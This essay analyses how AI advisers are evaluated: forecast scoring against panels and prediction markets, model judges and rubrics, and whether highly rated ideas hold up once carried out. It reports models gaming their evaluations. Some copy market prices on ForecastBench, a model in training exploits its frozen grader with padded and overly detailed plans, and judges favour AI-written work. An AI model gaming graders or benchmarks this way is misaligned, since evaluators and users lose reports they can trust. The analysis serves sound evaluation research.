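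Later research supports part of the ranking. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas of Europe in which restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters' favourite single measure was the stay-at-home order, but several later studies found only weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

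The forecasts of deaths without any new policy did resolve, and they were much too low:

| | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| **2021** | About 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

A forecaster who predicted 317,000 deaths for 2021 would have been about 207,000 away from the combined median and would probably have earned very little. This makes the estimates of lives saved doubtful, because there are more lives to save when more people are infected. The ranking of policies may still be right, since one policy can be better than another whether the pandemic is large or small.

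After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. The method requires forecasters to care more about the truth than the prize, and most of them probably did, but an AI system trained to maximise its score might not.

Long-range forecasts offer even fewer chances to catch a shared error. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risks in which forecasters also predicted one another's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments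 best. That's possible, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so forecasters with typical views would find the group easier to predict.

Forecasts of opinion are easy to mistake for forecasts of events. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on a panel survey about AI, after an error involving a question that asked forecasters to predict what the panel would later think. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing scores based on outcomes with scores based on closeness to other forecasters, which seems right when outcomes are available.

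### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also scores answers without knowing the truth, but it doesn't automatically penalise a minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns

log (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average (strictly, a geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

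Suppose 30% of a large group of experts choose the mixed plan, but the group expected, on average, that only 20% would. Those who chose it earn log(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41. The other 70% chose the large stockpile, which the group expected 80% to choose, so they earn log(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. Under reciprocal scoring, an expert in the minority would have to predict the majority's view to win.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who favours the mixed plan will usually think it more popular than its opponents do, and so will expect it to be more common than the group predicts. This makes honesty the best strategy if the group is large and its members start from the same background assumptions. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But a group of honest experts can still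 be wrong, and the score would not reveal it.

### Copying the market price

Evaluators can avoid recruiting a panel by scoring forecasts on unresolved questions against a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. An AI system can get a perfect score by copying the price. Suppose the price is 30% but the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% gets a penalty of (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and a copier gets none. If both are scored against the outcome instead, the expected penalty (Brier score) is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.33 for the copier, so the ranking reverses.

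ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the market price when they were given it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 also had the best score of any model on market questions. The scores were based on actual outcomes, but copying the prices still scored well because market prices are usually quite accurate.

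ForecastBench now rewards copying the market price less. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the benchmark's code and data in August 2026. The main leaderboard scores market questions only after they resolve, and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecaster gets credit only for beating that price. The models see a price from ten days earlier, so a model that copied it would do slightly worse than the market.

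Dominus calculates that copying the price shown would still earn a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions, which matches or beats 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Dominus recommends adding the price-copying score to the leaderboard, which would be easy and informative.

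A second leaderboard tests models without giving them prices, but Dominus says the institute plans to retire it. Withholding prices is also becoming less effective, because models with web access can look them up.

### When the panel expected too little

A market or a panel of superforecasters is usually a sensible guide, but AI progress has recently been an exception. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts were:

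| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Top score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test** | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic** | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
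| **Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time** | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

A forecaster who had predicted 90% on FrontierMath would have been four points from the September result but 58 points from Todd's forecast, and even further from most other people's. An evaluator scoring forecasters by closeness to the panel would have ranked them near the bottom.

The same effect occurs with probabilities. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, that year, a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Alpöge had found with Claude. A forecaster who had said 60% would have had a penalty of 0.30 for distance from the consensus and a Brier score of 0.16, while one who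 had said 5% would have had no penalty and a Brier score of 0.90.

Most of Todd's examples depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so they aren't separate failures. Anyone who expected progress to slow down would have been too low on nearly all of them. Some forecasts were also accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, though the same survey was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

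Results on one fast-moving subject are weak evidence of how accurate superforecasters are in general. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, and 16 races in one election is a small sample. A much larger study, covered in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), examined about a million resolved questions and found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some high-stakes areas. However, evaluators can't tell in advance which subject forecasters will do poorly on next.

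### AI and human forecasters in 2026

When questions resolve within months, evaluators don't need to score AI forecasts by their closeness to human ones. They can compare both with outcomes, and by that measure the best AI systems are now about level with the best people. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, one of the platform's own bots finished 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was first and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

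FutureEval, another Metaculus project, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

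In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024 on a different set of questions, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters, who do best in teams, worked alone and under severe time pressure. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

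### What human agreement can still add

Scoring forecasts by how close they are to those of superforecasters made sense when superforecasters clearly had the best records. If an AI adviser has an equally good record on the same kind of question, a gap between its forecast and theirs doesn't show which is wrong, so an evaluator has as much reason to mark down the superforecasters as the adviser.

Human forecasts are more useful as a second estimate. If two forecasters are equally accurate and neither leans high or low overall, the squared error of their average is (1 + ρ) / 2 times that of either one, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging removes a quarter of the squared error when the correlation is 0.5 and none when it is 1, so people who consult the same AI system before answering would add little. The ministry can also use large disagreements to decide which forecasts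 to examine more closely.

People may still have an advantage on the conditional and causal questions that ministries ask. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Where superforecasters are still ahead, closeness to their forecasts is some evidence of quality, though no stronger than the evidence that superforecasters are good at such questions. Evaluators can also check an adviser's unresolved forecasts for consistency, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

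The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to try to get real outcomes for causal questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, which shows directly what the decision caused. They can then give forecasters an ordinary Brier score on questions that would never resolve in the real world. A simulated civilisation is much simpler than a pandemic, so a good score in the game wouldn't show that an adviser can choose between stockpiling plans. But if AI systems did much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones even in the game, the ministry would have good reason not to rely on their records in the Metaculus Cup.

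## Model judges and rubrics in place of experts

Evaluators can check many forecasts against events, but they usually still need experts to grade plans and recommendations, which is slow and expensive. Suppose the ministry wants to compare five AI advisers on 2,000 planning questions each. That makes 10,000 memos, too many for nine epidemiologists to read. Evaluators usually have the experts grade a few dozen, check that a model judge gives similar grades, and let the model judge grade the rest.

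### Cost, consistency and written criteria

The main attraction of model judges is their low cost. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models turn a research idea into a research plan. Each model wrote three plans for each of 200 ideas from machine-learning papers in each of four set-ups, for a total of 19,200 plans. The model judge cost about 16 cents per plan, or roughly $3,100 for the whole set. A cheaper judge that was nearly as accurate would have cost under $100. An expert who spent 20 minutes on each plan would need 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work.

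Model judges are also easier to reuse. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of models on executives' decision tasks, favours human evaluation but admits that a second group of experts would give different scores. Once the original experts are unavailable, nobody can add a newer model without repeating the whole study. An evaluator who keeps a copy of a model judge can run it next year with the same instructions. A model judge's grades can also be quite stable. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues had model judges grade ten answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 5. The three grades for an answer never differed by more than half a point, even though the researchers selected the judges again each time.

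A written rubric also lets anyone read the grading criteria and object to them, whereas an expert working without one may mark a memo down for reasons that are never written down. Evaluators must write instructions for a model judge, but they can give experts a rubric too, so this is an advantage of rubrics more than of models.

### What a match with experts shows

Bao and colleagues built PolicyBench, a test of how well models understand Chinese and American public policy. Most of its questions have a fixed answer. For the open-ended ones, two model judges check how many of the key points in a reference answer appear in the response. To validate the judges, the researchers asked PhD candidates in public policy, whom they call senior experts, to grade a sample of responses with the same rubric. The judges' grades had a correlation of 0.87 with the candidates' grades, differed from them by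 0.42 points on average, and were within one point of them in 94% of cases.

These figures are limited evidence that the judges can replace experts. Bao and colleagues don't report how many responses the experts graded. On a scale from 0 to 5, being within one point is easy if most grades are similar. A judge that gave every response a 4 would be within one point whenever the experts gave between 3 and 5. More importantly, the experts and the judges worked from the same key points, so their agreement shows that they applied the list in the same way, but not that the list was right. The judges may give credit for correct points missing from the list, but only if they recognise them as correct.

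Huang and colleagues tested their judges on a similarly narrow task. They answered their rubrics' yes-or-no questions by hand for ten plans, based on five papers, and had five models answer the same questions. The best model's answers matched theirs 91% of the time, against 52% for random answers. Many of the questions ask only whether a plan contains something, such as a discussion of how attackers might misuse the work, and a model can usually find that in the text.

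Agreement is much lower when experts have to form an overall opinion. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compared a jury of three leading models with human experts on pairs of research plans, and found a kappa of only 0.30 between the two groups' majority verdicts. On *TASTE*, the best of 19 models matched researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. So a judge that passes a test of finding key points in a text may still be poor at telling which of two plans is better.

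Even a very close match with experts can't show that the judge's grades are valid. Suppose the experts' marks for pandemic plans correlate at 0.3 with how well the plans would work, and the judge's marks correlate at 0.87 with the experts'. If the differences between the judge and the experts have nothing to do with how well the plans work, the judge's correlation with results is 0.87 × 0.3, or 0.26. But they might have something to do with it. If *a* and *b* are the two known correlations, the third can be anywhere in the range

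ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here runs from −0.21 to 0.73. The judge could be much better than the experts or worse than useless, and comparing more of its marks with theirs would not settle which. Checking a judge against experts can pass on their standard, usually a little diluted, but it can't supply any validity that their ratings lacked.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat the model judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining its answers to several versions of the instructions. Combining answers helps with errors caused by the wording, but not with mistakes the judge makes every time.

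### Training a model on its own grades

Goel and colleagues used model grades both to train an adviser and to test it. They argue that carrying out every plan would be too slow and expensive, and that researchers can often spot a plan's flaws before anyone starts work.

The research goals came from 6,872 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. For each paper, one model wrote a goal that the paper had pursued, a rubric of 15 features that a valid plan must have, and a reference solution. A second model cut the rubric to ten items and chose the best of up to three sets of goal, rubric and solution per paper. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal and wrote plans for it.

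A copy of Qwen3-30B that was not updated during training graded the plans using the rubric and the reference solution. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and making efficient use of money and effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, and training made plans with higher rewards more likely.

A model can learn from a copy of itself because the copy has information from the paper that the model in training lacks, and because it is easier to check whether a plan includes a control experiment than to think of the experiment. This fits a finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models gained more from training on another model's labels when the two made different mistakes. In this case, the difference between the two models comes from the rubric.

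In early runs, the plans became much longer. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy each item, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words, but not the reasoning that came before it. A plan over the limit lost a full point, enough to cancel a perfect rubric score. Huang and colleagues found that two models scored higher when allowed to write longer plans, although GPT-5 stayed ahead of the others even when the length of its plans was restricted.

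Despite the word limit, the model learned to exploit its grader in other ways. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's grades kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge not used in training, stopped rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to overrate them. The frozen copy also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less so over time. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results. They say that a developer training the strongest model available would need human experts to judge when to stop, because there would be no stronger model to use as a judge.

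The same problem limits any validation done in advance. Experts check the judge on plans that exist at the time, but training then produces kinds of plans they never saw.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues had human experts check the result, which makes it much more convincing. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the trained and original models' plans for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, with 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments, give or take five percentage points, and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

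| Criterion | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| **Meets the requirements** | 77.1% |
| **Likely to give better results** | 73.4% |
| **Sound** | 72.5% |
| **Clear to carry out** | 43.7% |
| **Feasible, without needless complexity** | 36.4% |

Training seems to have made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that counts features and a grader that is bad at detecting waste. An understaffed ministry might reasonably prefer the original model's simpler plans.

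The experts also seem to have disagreed a lot about individual plans. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. If the experts had chosen independently, each with a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on any given goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and three. The experts clearly preferred the trained model overall, but there is little sign that they agreed on which goals it had handled better.

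Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for better results is a prediction. The study also compared two versions of one model, so it doesn't show how the plans compare with those of human researchers. For medical research and recent preprints in other fields, the reported improvements are based only on the judgments of a jury of three models.

### A rubric taken from one paper

A rubric taken from a published paper can require the method used in that paper even when other methods would also be good. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the goal is to automatically improve the documentation that AI models read before using software tools. Half of the ten rubric items repeat requirements in the goal. Some of the others require the plan to use trial and error to imitate how people learn to use a tool, and to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation.

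Another good plan might collect failures from ordinary use and stop when performance on a separate test no longer improves. It would meet the stated goal but could lose both items and score at most eight out of ten, while a mediocre imitation of the published method could earn both. Training on these scores makes the model less likely to propose unusual plans like this one.

Huang and colleagues recognise that one idea can lead to several equally good plans, so they tried to limit their rubrics to features that any reasonable plan would need. Some items allow alternatives, such as one that can be met with either a particular paper or similar work. But each rubric came from a single paper. One item requires the plan to train a model to refuse certain questions by showing it examples of refusals, so a plan that got the same refusals through written instructions would fail it.

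In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with both goal-specific rubrics and general guidelines produced plans that satisfied 29.7% of rubric items, compared with 20.9% for a model trained with the guidelines alone. However, the researchers scored the plans with the same kind of goal-specific rubrics, which favours the model trained on them.

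A plan's score also depends on how fully it is written up. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reference solutions, which a model had written based on the papers themselves, they satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues attribute this to important details that the model left out.

If the ministry took its rubric from a published plan for a large stockpile, the items might include the share of the population covered and a schedule for replacing expired drugs. A memo recommending the mixed plan would cover both in less detail, and would get no credit for its home care arrangements. The ministry could instead compare several published plans of different kinds and keep only the items that all of them need. That would be fairer to the mixed plan, but the more general rubric would be worse at separating a good plan from a mediocre one.

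### Models grading models' work

Model judges may also favour work by AI systems, including their own. Edwards and colleagues had GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and Llama 3 write policy recommendations. Each model then graded all three models' work on a three-point scale for how well it matched the human reviewers' recommendations. The researchers report that GPT-4o and Command R+ gave their own outputs higher scores.

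The gaps are small and inconsistent. When the models had no example to follow, GPT-4o rated its own recommendations 0.02 points higher than Command R+'s on average, but Llama 3 favored GPT-4o's over Command R+'s by more, 0.09 points. When the models had one example, GPT-4o rated Command R+'s recommendations 0.21 points higher than its own. The comparison with experts is more worrying. None of the automatic scores correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and two simple measures of textual similarity tended to match the experts better than the Llama 3 and Command R+ judges did.

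There is stronger evidence that models favour AI-written work in general. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc wrote one plan and three AI systems from mid-2025 wrote one each. Four human reviewers and two newer models then scored all 32 plans out of five without knowing who had written them:

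| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Four human reviewers** | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| **ChatGPT 5.5 Pro** | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers preferred the human-written plan on five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans on all eight. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but the human reviewers may have been partly wrong, since they often disagreed with one another and weren't necessarily experts on each topic. The rubric also gives top marks to plans with coherent phases and a precise list of tools, which the AI systems tended to write. The AI reviewers may have applied the rubric more literally than the human reviewers did.

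Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) is harder to explain in this way. Epoch tested models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. "Better" presumably means by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That is still an opinion, but it comes from people who know the work well.

Using a different company's model as the judge may not help. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both gave their highest average score to ChatGPT's plans. An evaluator who compared only AI advisers might never notice the judge's general preference for AI writing, but that preference could easily lead to the wrong choice between an AI adviser and a civil servant.

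### Mistakes that models share

Judges can also favour an adviser because it makes the same mistakes they do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answer, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

The researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

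Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect was weaker for larger judges but did not disappear. It probably occurs because a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it accepts mistakes it would also make.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

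Adding more model judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, asked 12 models which of two replies to a hateful message was more coherent. In one set-up, two of the models had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither had a kappa above 0.21 with the experts. Some of the gap may be because these were older open-weight models and the experts had scored the two replies equally in about half of the comparisons. Still, anyone who saw only the two models' verdicts would have thought them reliable. Similarly, five model judges could all approve a stockpile that is too large because they and the adviser had learned from the same flawed studies.

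### How many expert labels a judge can save

A judge that is unreliable on single memos can still be useful when its choices are averaged over many questions. Suppose experts would prefer one adviser's memo on 70% of questions, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever memo they prefer. It will choose that adviser's memo on 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56% of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 6-point lead over an even split could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the lead is clear. This is the best argument for judges like the jury with a kappa of 0.30, which Goel and colleagues describe as noisy on single plans but informative in aggregate.

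Averaging only removes random errors, though. If the judge consistently favours the other adviser's style, more questions will make the wrong result look more certain. This can happen even when the judge usually agrees with the experts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement could still put an adviser's score 15 percentage points too high or too low. When they used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of questions in a general knowledge test, to judge the ten best models on that test, the ranking changed substantially.

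Evaluators can correct for a model judge's bias by having experts grade a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 memos. Experts grade a random 100 of those memos and pass 90, while the judge passes 80 of the same 100. The judge is ten points too strict on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate for all 10,000 memos is 90%.

The correction is only as precise as the expert sample allows. With unlimited judge grades and the best weighting, each expert label is worth

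1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33, and the correlation has to exceed 0.71 before a label is worth more than two. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't do so when the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. In that case, a judge can save at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

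For example, suppose an adviser and a judge each get 90 of 100 two-option questions right, and the judge rejects any answer that differs from its own. At best, the judge rejects all ten of the adviser's wrong answers. Its own ten mistakes are then on questions the adviser got right, so it also rejects ten correct answers, and half of its rejections are wrong. In this best case, the correlation is 0.67, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels.

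The result assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that the expert labels are correct, so using a judge to halve the number of labels needed doesn't correct the experts' mistakes. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

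Judges can save experts more work on narrow questions that are easier to check than to answer. The best judge in Huang and colleagues' study was right about 91% of rubric items. If a judge is that accurate on both satisfied and unsatisfied items, and an adviser satisfies about 60% of them, using the judge makes each expert label as informative as roughly three without it. The ministry could therefore leave a model to check whether each memo states its assumptions about severity or allows for expired drugs. But suppose the ministry wants to know how often a leading adviser picks the better plan, and would need 300 expert verdicts to find out. If the judge is no better than the adviser, the ministry's epidemiologists would still have to provide at least 150 of those verdicts.

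## Whether highly rated advice works better

Even if the ministry's epidemiologists provide those 150 verdicts, nobody will know whether the plans they prefer work better than the ones they reject. Finding out directly means carrying out every piece of advice the experts rated and comparing the results with the ratings. A ministry can't do this with stockpiling plans, but a few groups of researchers have done it with research ideas.

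### What a fair test needs

Evaluators have to collect the ratings before anyone knows the results, because a rater who has heard that a plan failed will easily find flaws in it. They also have to carry out the advice that the experts disliked. Organisations usually act only on advice they like, so nobody learns how the rest would have done, and ratings look less useful than they are. Suppose ratings and results both follow a bell curve and are correlated at 0.5 across all proposals, but a funder carries out only the top-rated fifth. Within that fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.26, because the proposals' ratings differ much less.

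Researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas because, if they could choose, the most skilled might pick the highest-rated ideas, and their skill would make the ratings look accurate. Blind review matters when people judge the finished work, because knowing that an AI system had the idea, or that an earlier panel rated it highly, may affect a reviewer's score.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that carrying out ideas gives a more direct signal than rating them, but takes a lot of resources and mixes the quality of the idea with the skill of whoever implements it. The implementers must also stick to the original idea, since a clever researcher can get good results from a bad one by quietly replacing it.

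### Ideas that reviewers found novel

The largest test of this kind began as a rating study. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, only about 200 of them distinct per topic, and ranked them. A model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in one style to hide their source. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10, spending about half an hour on each review.

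The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in every statistical test used. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68) and slightly lower for feasibility, but neither difference was significant. The human ideas probably weren't their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and the other half sorted those ideas the same way 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished conference papers reach 66% to 72% on the same measure.

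The spread of the scores also shows how noisy they were. Individual overall scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90, and each idea had about 2.4 reviews. If all 49 ideas had been equally good, random differences between reviewers would have given the ideas' average scores a standard deviation of about

1.90 / √2.4 ≈ 1.2

The actual figure was 1.16, so the overall scores give no clear evidence that any human idea was better than another. The AI ideas show some real variation, with a figure of 1.34 compared with about 1.1 from chance alone.

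### A hundred hours on each idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether it came from an AI or a human. Twenty-four got an AI idea and 19 got a human one. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

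Fifty-eight reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were. The two groups got almost identical marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea, so the AI ideas probably didn't happen to go to worse researchers. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish, only one of them because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
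|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on all four measures, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant on every measure.

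The human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but this lead could easily be due to chance. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 19 human ideas with the 24 AI ones, no difference was significant. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the lead is significant on every measure except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are mostly evidence about that project, not about AI ideas in general.

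Luck probably also explains part of the AI ideas' larger fall. The AI ideas drawn for researchers to carry out had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The human ideas drawn had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for their full set. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to drop when new people score the same thing. Measured from the full sets' averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points for effectiveness and the human ideas 0.3, which reduces the difference between the falls from 1.8 points to about 1.1. This may overcorrect, since the AI ideas drawn could really have been better than average.

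### Early scores and late scores

For anyone who relies on ratings, the comparison between AI and human ideas matters less than whether the ideas with the best early scores also did best later. Within each group, they mostly didn't:

| Correlation between early and late scores | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| **Excitement** | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| **Effectiveness** | 0.17 | 0.02 |
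| **Overall** | −0.09 | 0.16 |

With so few ideas, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so these figures are compatible with either no relation or a modest one. A study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At 103 hours per idea, that would take nearly 9,000 hours, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

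Noise in the scores also lowers the correlations. Suppose the early averages had a reliability of 0.2 and the late ones 0.6. Even if the stable parts of the two sets matched perfectly, the expected correlation between the observed scores would be only √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.35. A much larger panel might therefore have predicted the late scores better, but a research director who chooses a project after reading two or three reviews has only the noisy scores.

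### Why the scores fell

Changes to the ideas explain little of the fall. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments. Six AI ideas had proposed expensive studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with model judges. At least one early reviewer had praised such a study as a possible major contribution, but leaving out all six ideas doesn't change the main result.

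The early reviewers often had to assume a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. The later reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simpler one, that the experiments had compared it only with the simplest alternatives, or that it took a lot of resources to run. The polish of the AI-written text may also have raised the early scores.

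The scores given after the experiments are still expert opinions, though better informed. Novelty and excitement remain matters of taste. Effectiveness is closer to a measured result, because the form defined a 3 as roughly equal to existing methods and a 5 as mixed results. The averages of 4.1 and 4.8 mean the typical idea of either kind didn't work very well.

A judge that sees only the final text also can't tell which version of an idea has been through experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewrites of the same ideas. A judge reading only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it look up related papers did not prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some may have been real improvements.

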